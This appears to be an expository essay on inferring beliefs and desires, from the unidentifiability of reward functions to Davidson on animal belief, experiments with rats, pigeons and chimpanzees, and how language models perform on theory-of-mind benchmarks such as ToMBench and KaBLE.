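Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational an agent is. They describe the agent as having two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns these rewards into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer already knows the agent's policy, π, which is what the agent would do in every situation. She has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

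*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every policy. The proof is very short. Whatever the reward function is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the policy regardless. For a man who usually takes an umbrella when he expects rain, the possible explanations include these:

- He wants to stay dry and is fairly good at getting what he wants.
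- He wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- At every moment, he wants to do exactly what he is doing.
- He wants to get wet and is bad at getting what he wants, so he usually does the opposite of what would work.

Watching him for longer would not help, because the observer already knows everything he would do. An observer who knew that an agent always acted optimally could resolve some other ambiguities by watching it in enough different environments.

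Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the planner and the reward function. They argue that this doesn't pick out the right explanation, for three reasons:

1. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward function and get the policy back. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
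2. The second and third explanations consist of the policy and a short instruction, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The fourth explanation is the first with the planner and the reward function both reversed. Reversing them takes only a few more symbols, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expressed the correct explanation as a single character.

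Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the second and third. It would have to specify people's biases in detail. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change how much someone will pay for an item, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation is the more serious problem, because it does not depend on the conjecture. A machine that tried to help people but inferred the reverse of their desires would work against them.

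People may still be able to tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. They infer that people must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone.

Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer who makes the wrong assumptions will miss what the agent really wants, but Davidson thought that attributing beliefs and desires to someone already involves treating him as largely rational. He would not take seriously the alternative explanation that a man wants to get wet and systematically fails, because such a pattern would give no reason to call the man's state a desire to get wet.

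Researchers can also look for evidence beyond behaviour. A planner that compares outcomes works differently from one that ignores rewards, and examining the brain or program might show which kind it is. This evidence matters especially for language models, whose behaviour raises the same problem.

### Changing what the agent knows or wants

If an observer can assume that an agent is roughly rational, she can learn much more by changing one part of its situation at a time. Suppose that she tells Harold the library is closed. On another occasion, she tells him that his essay deadline has moved back a month, so he now has only a mild wish for the book. The three explanations of his walk make different predictions:

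| | Told that the library is closed | Deadline moves back |
|---|---|---|
| He has a mild wish for a book and thinks the library is open | Stays at home | Still goes |
| He needs a book badly and thinks the library is probably closed | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| He is returning a book to the drop box | Still goes | Still goes |

The first change affects what Harold believes but not what he wants, and the second does the reverse. Neither change alone would distinguish all three explanations.

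The false-belief test uses the first method. Maxi wants his chocolate whether or not he sees his mother move it, so if he searches in a different place when he hasn't seen the move, the difference must come from what he believes. The student's walk to the far parking spot is similar, because halfway through he learns what is there, while his tastes stay the same. Devaluation experiments, which make a reward less attractive to an animal, use the second method.

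A second experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that observers who already know what an agent wants can use its path to work out what it must have seen. The researchers told participants which of three food carts the agent liked best, second best and least. Participants could not see where the carts were and had to infer their locations from the agent's search. Either of the agent's two favourites might be closed. Across 19 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements.

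But giving someone new information doesn't rule out the rescaling trick. Suppose the man with the umbrella hears a forecast that is twice as likely on wet days as on dry ones. On the first description, his probability of rain rises from 0.6 to 0.75. On the second, it rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. But on both descriptions, the expected utility of taking the umbrella is now twice that of leaving it. Whatever evidence he receives, the two descriptions will still predict the same choices, as long as he interprets it the same way on both.

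An experimenter who changes an agent's information therefore still has to assume that the agent values the rewards as much as before. Using the same food in every trial doesn't guarantee this. When chimpanzees gave up on the better food because a competitor had seen where it was, they may have thought the competitor had taken it, or they may have found food less attractive once a competitor had seen it. Researchers could test the second possibility by letting a competitor see the food but not reach it, and then offering it to the chimpanzee directly. If she took it as eagerly as usual, the change in her earlier choices would more likely reflect her beliefs.

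## What it takes to have beliefs and desires

Davidson argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, which would rule out explaining a chimpanzee's choices by her beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he claimed that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief. If he was right, a creature that cannot attribute beliefs has no beliefs or desires of its own, so it would need a theory of mind even to want food.

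### Davidson's argument

Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree. Such questions have answers when they are about a person. Mitch, for instance, can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. But it is hard to see what would settle the question about the dog. Davidson also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree. That would take many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has them.

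Desires depend on beliefs in the same way. A dog that wants the cat to come down from the tree must have some beliefs about cats and trees, or we would have no reason to say it wants that. Davidson concludes that beliefs, desires and intentions "come only as a matched set".

He admits that these points show only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His main argument goes further. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it in these steps:

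1. A creature that has desires, hopes or any other attitudes of this kind also has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs, desires, hopes or other such attitudes.

Davidson supports the second step by considering surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson thinks the man is surprised because he notices a contrast between what he believed and how things turned out. To notice this, he must be aware that his earlier belief was false, so he must have a belief about a belief. A man who had never thought about the coin would not be surprised to find the pocket empty.

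For the third step, Davidson argues that someone with the concept of belief must understand that the truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. He holds that people acquire this idea by communicating. When two people respond to the same wolf and to each other's responses, each can check their own reaction against the other's. A creature on its own would have no basis for the idea of getting something wrong.

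Davidson knew that people explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that they often have no better explanation. He compares these people to someone who knows nothing about engineering and sees a heat-seeking missile turn towards an aeroplane. This person might reasonably suppose that the missile wants to destroy the plane, but would be wrong. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words*, reads Davidson as radically sceptical about whether creatures without language think, but not as flatly denying it.

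### Surprise without the concept of belief

Young children are a problem for Davidson's argument. Roskies points out that two- and three-year-olds say what they want and what they think, although most psychologists hold that they don't fully understand belief until about four. If the false-belief test measures whether a child has the concept of belief, these children have beliefs without the concept, and the second step is false. If infants already have the concept, as Onishi and Baillargeon concluded from their looking-time experiment, then the concept doesn't require language, and the third step is false. Doubts about the infant experiments don't help Davidson, because they strengthen the case against the second step.

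Davidson may have had a simpler concept in mind, the idea that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies replies that infants show surprise long before they can speak. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two.

However, an infant can respond to a mismatch without thinking that she was wrong. A weather program can flag a large difference between its forecast and the day's temperature, but this doesn't show that it has the concept of a forecast. Davidson could therefore insist on a fuller kind of surprise, in which the man with the empty pocket thinks, "I was mistaken."

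But a creature doesn't seem to need this fuller surprise to have a belief. A man might represent the coin as being in his pocket and reach for it. When he feels nothing, he represents the pocket as empty and looks elsewhere, without comparing the two states. His first state was false and guided his action, which is most of what people mean by a false belief. The simple kind of surprise may come with having beliefs, but only the fuller kind requires the concept of belief. Roskies similarly concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through.

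*Animal Belief* (2000) also rejects Davidson's argument but defends his conclusion. It argues that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in her beliefs from a change in the world, and that this requires language. For example, a dog that finds no ball under the sofa would have to be able to think either that the ball has moved or that it was never there. This requirement seems too strong, since a woman looking for her keys often just tries the next place without deciding whether she was wrong about the last one.

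Davidson's point about the network of beliefs is harder to dismiss. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, accepts that an animal's reasons must be connected with one another and that it must be able to make mistakes. But she argues that its reasons may apply only in certain contexts, such as dealing with social rivals, and that the animal needn't be able to combine them freely with everything else it thinks. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* likewise allows that animals can have simple thoughts. It argues that Davidson's claim about the concept of belief is not compelling, but that his other arguments help to show how far thought requires language. When we say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, we may be describing its belief too precisely. The dog may have no belief about an oak as such, but it could still have one about the big thing it is barking at.

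### Whether desires can exist without beliefs

Philosophers who reject Davidson's view of animals often accept his first step, which can be true even if the others are false. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. But this is a claim about explanation, and whether a creature could have a desire without any beliefs depends on what beliefs and desires are.

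In *True Believers*, Dennett argued that any system really has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance towards it. To take this stance, the observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicts that it will do whatever would be rational.

A thermostat is the simplest case. One can say it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder and therefore turns on the boiler. Dennett allowed this but thought it tells us very little, since the thermostat can do so few things. Its "belief" is hardly about temperature, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and a valve. If engineers gave it more ways to sense and heat the room, fewer other interpretations would fit. Dennett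 thought there was no precise point at which real beliefs would begin.

On this account, a system can't have desires without beliefs, because the observer needs both to predict what it will do. If she predicts the thermostat's behavior from its target and the actual temperature of the room, she is using the teleological stance and attributing only a goal. That method fails if the sensor sticks at 15 degrees, because the boiler will keep running in a room that is already warm. To predict that, she has to consider what the thermostat "thinks" the temperature is, much as she would with Maxi.

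Dennett's intentional stance allows beliefs to be attributed very widely. Sunflowers turn towards the sun and mimosa leaves fold when touched, and one could describe both in terms of beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, object that anyone who thinks such states are real must be able to say when attributing them would be wrong. Dennett also thought that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, with nothing to settle which pattern shows the agent's real beliefs. Davidson replied that if having a belief means exhibiting a certain pattern, the belief is as real as the pattern, and that Dennett had given no reason to rule out objective grounds for choosing between interpretations.

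On representational accounts, what a system believes and wants depends on its internal representations and how it uses them. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, an animal believes that the cat is up the tree if it has an inner representation with that content and uses it as information about how things are. It wants the cat to be up the tree if it uses the same representation as a goal. Fodor thought that these representations form an inner language, but as Roskies notes, an animal could have such a language without being able to speak. On these accounts, two systems could behave identically but differ in what they believe, if only one of them had the right representations.

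Here it is easier to imagine desires without beliefs. Suppose a robot stores a picture of a tidy room and moves objects until its camera image matches the picture. It keeps no record of where anything is. If the camera image counts as perception and not as belief, one could say the robot has a desire but no beliefs. But without any information about the room, the stored picture would never guide an action, and there would be little reason to call it a desire.

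Dispositional accounts identify beliefs and desires with tendencies. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984 that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, he proposed, is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. He defines each state in terms of the other, so on his account neither can exist alone.

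Eric Schwitzgebel's broader account of belief, published in 2002, includes tendencies to feel and think as well as to act. If we apply the same idea to desire, a newborn baby who cries when cold and calms down when warm has some of the tendencies of a person who wants to be warm. She lacks others, such as moving towards a heater, that depend on beliefs about what would warm her. Schwitzgebel argues that when someone has only part of the usual pattern for a belief, there may be no simple answer to whether they have it, and the same could be true of the baby's desire for warmth.

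### States that describe and direct at once

All these accounts treat belief and desire as two kinds of state. In 1995 the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that the simplest representations are both at once. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

When a honeybee finds nectar, she does a dance that both indicates where it is and directs other bees to go there. A hen's food call signals that there is food and summons her chicks to eat it. Millikan thought many animals have inner states that both describe and direct in this way. A frog might have a single state that registers a fly to the left and makes the frog snap to the left, without a separate representation of the fly or a separate desire to eat it.

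Such a state has both directions of fit. It is inaccurate if there is no fly, and unfulfilled if the frog doesn't catch one. A creature with only combined states would therefore have neither beliefs nor desires in the ordinary sense, even though its states guide its behavior.

Millikan argued that separate beliefs and desires require more machinery, because something has to put them together before they can lead to action. The benefit is flexibility, since a person who believes there is a bull in a field can use that belief to avoid the bull, feed it or warn somebody else. If the frog's state is a combined one, it can only make the frog snap. So one way to look for separate beliefs is to see whether an animal can use the same information for different purposes.

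### Two tests for an animal's action

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed a way to test whether an animal acts on a belief and a desire. They were concerned with a particular kind of belief, that an action causes an outcome. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, and because it wants food, then its pressing should meet two criteria:

- **Belief:** the pressing should change if it no longer causes the food to arrive.
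- **Desire:** the pressing should change if the food loses its value for the rat.

The most famous test of the second criterion is an outcome devaluation experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused to eat that kind. For some rats this was the kind they had pressed the lever for, and for others it was the second kind.

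Finally, the rats got the lever back, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something nasty. They must have remembered which pellet the lever used to deliver and combined this with their new dislike of that pellet. A rat with only a habit of pressing when it saw a lever would have kept pressing as much as before.

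Long training seems to produce such habits. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in rats that had earned 500. The two groups' behavior had looked the same, but only the first group's pressing still depended on wanting the pellets. It is therefore risky to infer a desire just because an animal keeps doing something that gets it food.

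Observers can also easily misjudge what an animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson give an example from Dickinson's work with Gerard Dawson, in which hungry rats worked for sugar solution or food pellets. Making these rats thirsty changed how hard they worked for the sugar solution only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty, though an experimenter might expect thirst alone to be enough. The rats apparently had to learn what the sugar solution was worth to them when they were thirsty. This fits Wellman and Woolley's distinction between a drive and a desire, because the rats' thirst did not by itself make them work for a drink.

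### When approaching the food makes it go away

Some actions that look purposeful fail the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger published an experiment in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick but twice as fast. The bowl therefore drew away when the chick walked towards it and caught up when the chick walked away. The chicks never properly learned to walk away, and kept chasing the bowl.

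The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might still have believed that approaching the bowl got them food. They reached it perhaps about 30% of the time, which could be enough to sustain the belief.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged that food would arrive only if the pigeon did not peck. Over 40 trials, the pigeon went through the same cycle twice:

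1. It pecked at the signal and got no food.
2. It gradually stopped pecking.
3. Food began to follow the signal again.
4. It started pecking again.

If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, it made the pigeon start pecking again. The simplest explanation is that the pigeon pecked at whatever signalled food, regardless of what pecking achieved. The pigeon may have been in one of Millikan's combined states, which both registers that food is coming and directs the bird to peck.

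The pigeon also shows why researchers need both criteria. If the food had made it ill and it had then pecked less, it would have met the desire criterion. But its pecking could still have been an automatic response that weakened when the signal no longer meant something good, so researchers couldn't conclude that it had a desire without a belief.

The tests are less useful for showing that an animal has no beliefs. The chick might know where the bowl is but be unable to stop itself running towards it, much as a person can't help flinching from a spider behind glass. Heyes and Dickinson accept that when an experiment has no effect on behaviour, either the action doesn't depend on a belief and a desire or the experimenter has changed the wrong thing.

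Allen and Bekoff also thought that beliefs might influence behaviour without reasoning about means and ends. A bee's map of its surroundings, for example, might represent the world even if the bee has no beliefs about what its actions cause. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then distinguish a belief from a state that merely triggers the right behaviour. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even automatic responses look sensible there. The difference shows up in unusual situations, such as when food moves away from an animal that approaches it.

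### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Beliefs should respond to evidence as well as guide action. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues examined how chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary revised their choices. According to Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational*, the chimpanzees saw two boxes, one containing food. They received a clue about one box and chose, then received a clue about the other and could choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something move when the experimenter shook the box was a weak one.

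The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when the second clue was weaker, so they were not just following the latest clue. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on experiments of the same design with 15 chimpanzees, reports clear differences in each of the first two experiments (*p* < 0.001).

Engelmann acknowledges in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that an animal can revise its beliefs "without really thinking about the evidence". A chimpanzee might simply find the sight of food more attractive than a rattle. The remaining experiments tried to find out more about how the chimpanzees used the clues:

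- In the third, there was a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another and none for a third. When the experimenters removed the first box, the chimpanzees consistently chose the one with the weak clue, so they had kept track of it.
- In the fourth, chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they heard a rattle and then the sound of a second piece of food dropping into the box than when they heard the same rattle twice.
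- In the fifth, the experimenters undermined the original clue, for instance by showing that the box contained a stone that could have made the noise. The chimpanzees then tended to switch to the other box.

The conference abstract describes the controls for undermined evidence in an experiment with 22 chimpanzees. After some of the rattles, the experimenter revealed a leaf instead of a stone. Like the stone, the leaf wasn't the hidden food, but it couldn't have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzees first saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (*p* < 0.001).

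The chimpanzees' different responses to the stone and the leaf are good evidence that they had something like beliefs. The stone gave them no direct information about the other box. It mattered because it explained the noise that had led them to their first choice, so they must have retained a connection between the noise and where they expected the food to be. A state that registered a rattle and directed them to that box would not explain the difference in their responses.

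Engelmann makes the stronger claim that chimpanzees explicitly represent their evidence and weigh it, which would be a form of thinking about thinking. The results don't require this. Suppose that a chimpanzee starts with a probability of 50% that the food is in the first box, that food always rattles, and that one box in five contains a rattling stone whether or not it contains food. Bayes' rule gives the probability of food after a rattle:

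0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

Once the stone appears, it explains the noise, and the probability falls back to 50%. The chimpanzee now has no reason to stay with its first choice and should switch more often than if it had seen a leaf. To get this right, the chimpanzee needs to represent food, stones and noises, but it doesn't need to represent its own beliefs or think of the noise as evidence.

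In Jones and Call's (2024) *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, chimpanzees chose a cup and could then exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. They may have realised that their guess could be wrong, as the title suggests, or they may only have had a weaker expectation of finding food in the cup.

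Either interpretation is awkward for Davidson. If chimpanzees do think about whether their beliefs are well founded, they have at least a simple concept of belief, even though they lack language. If they don't, they still have states that can be false, that guide their choices and that change when the evidence for them is undermined. Davidson would have to deny that these states are beliefs, and his only reason would be that the chimpanzees can't think about them.

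The study provides less evidence about desires, because the experimenters could assume that the chimpanzees wanted the food throughout. To show that the information in these states is separate from wanting the food, they could let a chimpanzee work out which box holds apple, let her eat her fill of apple, and then offer her a reward for choosing the empty box.

Other animals and young children have done worse on related tests. In *Nonverbal Rationality*, Blakey and colleagues (2025) had two-year-olds, dogs and pigs watch one person who always indicated the correct location of a reward and another who was right only half the time. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* explains that subjects who had learned this difference should have been less willing to follow the second person when both people used a new signal, but neither the children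 nor the animals made the distinction.

In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, three-year-olds also failed a test that apes passed. Participants chose the larger of two rewards, then saw both from another angle through lenses that changed their apparent size. When the second view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-olds peeked into the boxes from above before deciding, but three-year-olds did not. Few people would conclude from this that three-year-olds have no beliefs about which reward is larger, so an animal that fails to question its evidence may have beliefs too.

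## Whether language models attribute beliefs and desires to others

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Unlike apes, they can say where Maxi will look for his chocolate, and researchers have given them many of the tests that psychologists designed for children. The results bear on whether models can attribute mental states to others, not on whether models have mental states themselves.

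### Passing the false-belief test

In 2024 Michal Kosinski published a study that used forty new false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to a task could undo such success. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many examples of this kind, the older model GPT-3.5 passed the original task but still attributed a false belief in the altered one.

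A model could make this mistake because it had only learned how such stories usually end, or because it understood false beliefs but failed to work out that people can see into a transparent bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that many of these errors come from a poor grasp of the situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A model, like a three-year-old, can therefore fail a false-belief task for reasons that have little to do with belief.

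### Scores for belief and desire

Researchers have tested language models on belief more than on any other mental state, according to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). To look for a gap between desire and belief like the one in children, researchers also need the same models' scores on desire. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) provided such scores in *ToMBench*, using 2,860 new multiple-choice questions sorted by mental state. They also gave the questions to twenty graduate students.

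| | Graduate students | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 89% | 83% |
| Desire | about 80% | 70% |
| Knowledge | 82% | 52% |

GPT-4 did better on the belief questions than on the desire questions, the reverse of what Wellman and Woolley found in young children. But the graduate students also did better on belief, and they presumably understood both, so the desire questions may have been harder.

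The low score for knowledge is also misleading because it includes questions about pretending, on which GPT-4 got only 27%. In one of these, a robot on a space station without plants sways from side to side, and answering correctly requires inferring that the robot can't be imitating a flower because it knows nothing about flowers. On questions about what a person who has left a room has seen and knows, GPT-4 got 93%, close to the students' 95%.

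Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, tested newer models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 93% on belief, 66% on desire and 63% on knowledge. It scored about ten points higher than GPT-4 on belief but no higher on desire, although the two studies averaged the questions differently.

This looks like a consistent advantage for belief until one compares different benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also wrote a harder set of 800 questions, called ToMBench-Hard, and *XToM* (2025) tested models in several languages. DeepSeek R1 took all three tests:

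| DeepSeek R1's score on | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 78% | 56% |
| *XToM* (its highest scores in any language) | 63% | 67% |
| ToMBench-Hard | 46% | 58% |

The order reverses even with the same model, so it must depend largely on the questions. Belief questions become much harder when they concern beliefs about beliefs. In one ToMBench-Hard example, Mike leaves a factory and Mary moves a hammer from the top of a transparent box to the inside. The question is where Mary thinks Mike will believe the hammer is when he returns. The number of possible answers matters too. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85% on a benchmark with two options per question and 65% on one with fifteen options and many beliefs about beliefs.

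Some desire questions test something other than desire. In another ToMBench-Hard story, James is an ambitious lawyer, Emily is a painter who cares little for status, and James invites Emily to an event. The correct answer is that he invites her to an art gallery. The story already makes clear what each of them likes, so the model has to guess whether James will be considerate.

At least one official answer seems to be wrong. Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. The official answer is a museum tour, though the story includes nothing about what Ethan likes. DeepSeek R1's answer, the rainforest, seems more sensible but was marked wrong.

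These scores therefore don't show that either state is easier for models to attribute. A fair comparison would need pairs of stories as closely matched as Wellman and Woolley's, in which only the character's desire or belief differed.

### Why models need not follow children's order

There is little reason to expect language models to learn about desires before beliefs. Most explanations of why children do so, such as toddlers' quarrels and Bob's shortcut with the cookie jar, depend on the circumstances of childhood.

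A language model learns from text written mainly by people who have long understood both desires and beliefs. It doesn't see the events described, so it depends on writers to say what a character has noticed or missed. Its training text is also likely to include many false-belief stories. Chen and colleagues point out that these stories follow a fixed pattern in which one person moves an object without another knowing. They think this is why GPT-4 did better than the graduate students on the false-belief task itself.

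The scores of a finished model also can't show whether it learned to attribute desires before beliefs. Researchers would have to test copies saved at different stages of training. Even if desires came first, the reason might be that the training text has more simple statements about what people want than about what they believe, not that desire is an easier concept.

### When the user is wrong

In ordinary use, a model often needs to keep track of what its user believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can do this, using a benchmark called KaBLE. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. Half of the 1,000 statements are true and half are false, but the correct answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user believes, not whether X is true.

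Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks (*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). All the models had trouble acknowledging false beliefs that the user stated in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

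Young children make a similar error in the memory-for-complements task, where they often report the facts instead of what someone believed. But the models did not seem to lack the concept of false belief altogether. In the 2024 results, *Belief in the Machine* reports average scores of 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own. A model with no concept of false belief should have scored about the same on both.

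Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, offer a better explanation. They asked ten models the same question in 18 ways, replacing "believe" with expressions such as "suppose" or "was told". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

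The reversal makes sense if the models were often checking whether X was true. When someone says she seriously doubts X, a model doing this will tend to answer yes if X is false, because her doubt is justified, and no if X is true.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. About 43% of the sample that Nguyen and Salim examined consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that either required the models to check the facts or told them not to. The table shows average accuracy on false statements:

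| What the user says | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

If one instruction can correct so many of the errors, the models must already be able to report a false belief. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion. Bloom and German made a similar point about children, who may take the question about Maxi to mean where he *should* look. But the instruction did not remove every error. Nguyen and Salim also tested only models that anyone can download, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

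Task confusion could also make a model seem to understand desires better than beliefs when it doesn't. Suppose a user says that she wants it to snow in July and asks whether she wants this. A model that tends to correct false claims would probably say yes, because she has made no false claim to correct. It would do better on the question about desire only because that question gave it less opportunity to go wrong.

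### Acting on what others know

In all these tests, models only answer questions. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game to test whether models can also act on what they attribute to others.

The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The model reads about a room in which players come and go and put objects into containers. It then learns which player must say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player, or pass. Asking or telling reduces the score by half a point, so the model should do either only when it would help.

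For example, the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves. An opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. If the teammate has to answer, the model should tell him that the bag contains a ball. If nobody had touched the apple, the model should pass.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to choose an action without first writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models did about as well as people at judging what others knew and believed. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were almost always right.

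Ackerman also lengthened the stories by adding either irrelevant events or changes in what the players knew or believed. For models that answered without written reasoning, irrelevant events had no consistent effect, but changes in knowledge or belief reduced accuracy, even when the number of events stayed the same. This suggests that the models were tracking the players' knowledge and beliefs, not just recognising a familiar kind of story.

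Models that could say what someone believed could not always act on it. When Ackerman asked six models directly what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time. But in his control experiments, models that did not write out their reasoning chose the right action only 64% of the time when they had to distinguish a mistaken teammate from one who was right. They erred partly because they tended to give their teammate information he didn't need. Their score rose to 97% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, so they evidently understood the rules.

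Other tests show the same difference. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 98% on SimpleToM's questions about what a character is aware of, 74% on what she will do, and 49% on whether her behaviour is reasonable. Toddlers show roughly the opposite pattern, since they take account of what a parent has missed when they ask for a toy, long before they can answer questions about false beliefs.

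The models had most trouble recognising their own ignorance. If a model's character left the room while other players stayed, something might have changed, so the model should have asked its teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance. Even when Ackerman put the question in words, six models averaged only 62%. He notes that children don't manage something similar until after the age of five. This difficulty counts as a weakness in theory of mind on Premack and Woodruff's definition, which includes attributing mental states to oneself.

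The game barely tests whether models attribute desires, because everyone wants points and the rules state who is on which side. Ackerman leaves open whether his findings extend to desires. In a version that tested desires, players might want different objects, and the model would have to infer from a teammate's earlier choices which one to get for him.

### Understanding or a learned rule

The behaviour-rule objection applies even more strongly to models than to apes. An ape would have to discover for itself that people look for things where they last saw them, whereas this rule is probably in a model's training data, along with the psychology papers that discuss it.

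Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, provide evidence that models sometimes rely on such rules. They tested twelve models on a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed, that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both parts could be true. Most of the models judged such sentences much as people do, and rewording the sentences made little difference. The models were also far more accepting of the sentences when a speaker was only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

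Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what a speaker with particular evidence and beliefs could say, and separately what a person who said each sentence might believe. The models attributed the absurd sentence to speakers who would not have said it according to the models' earlier answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences and were not reasoning about the speaker. The inconsistency is stronger evidence for this than the mentions of Moore, since a philosophy student might also think of Moore first and still understand why the sentence is odd.

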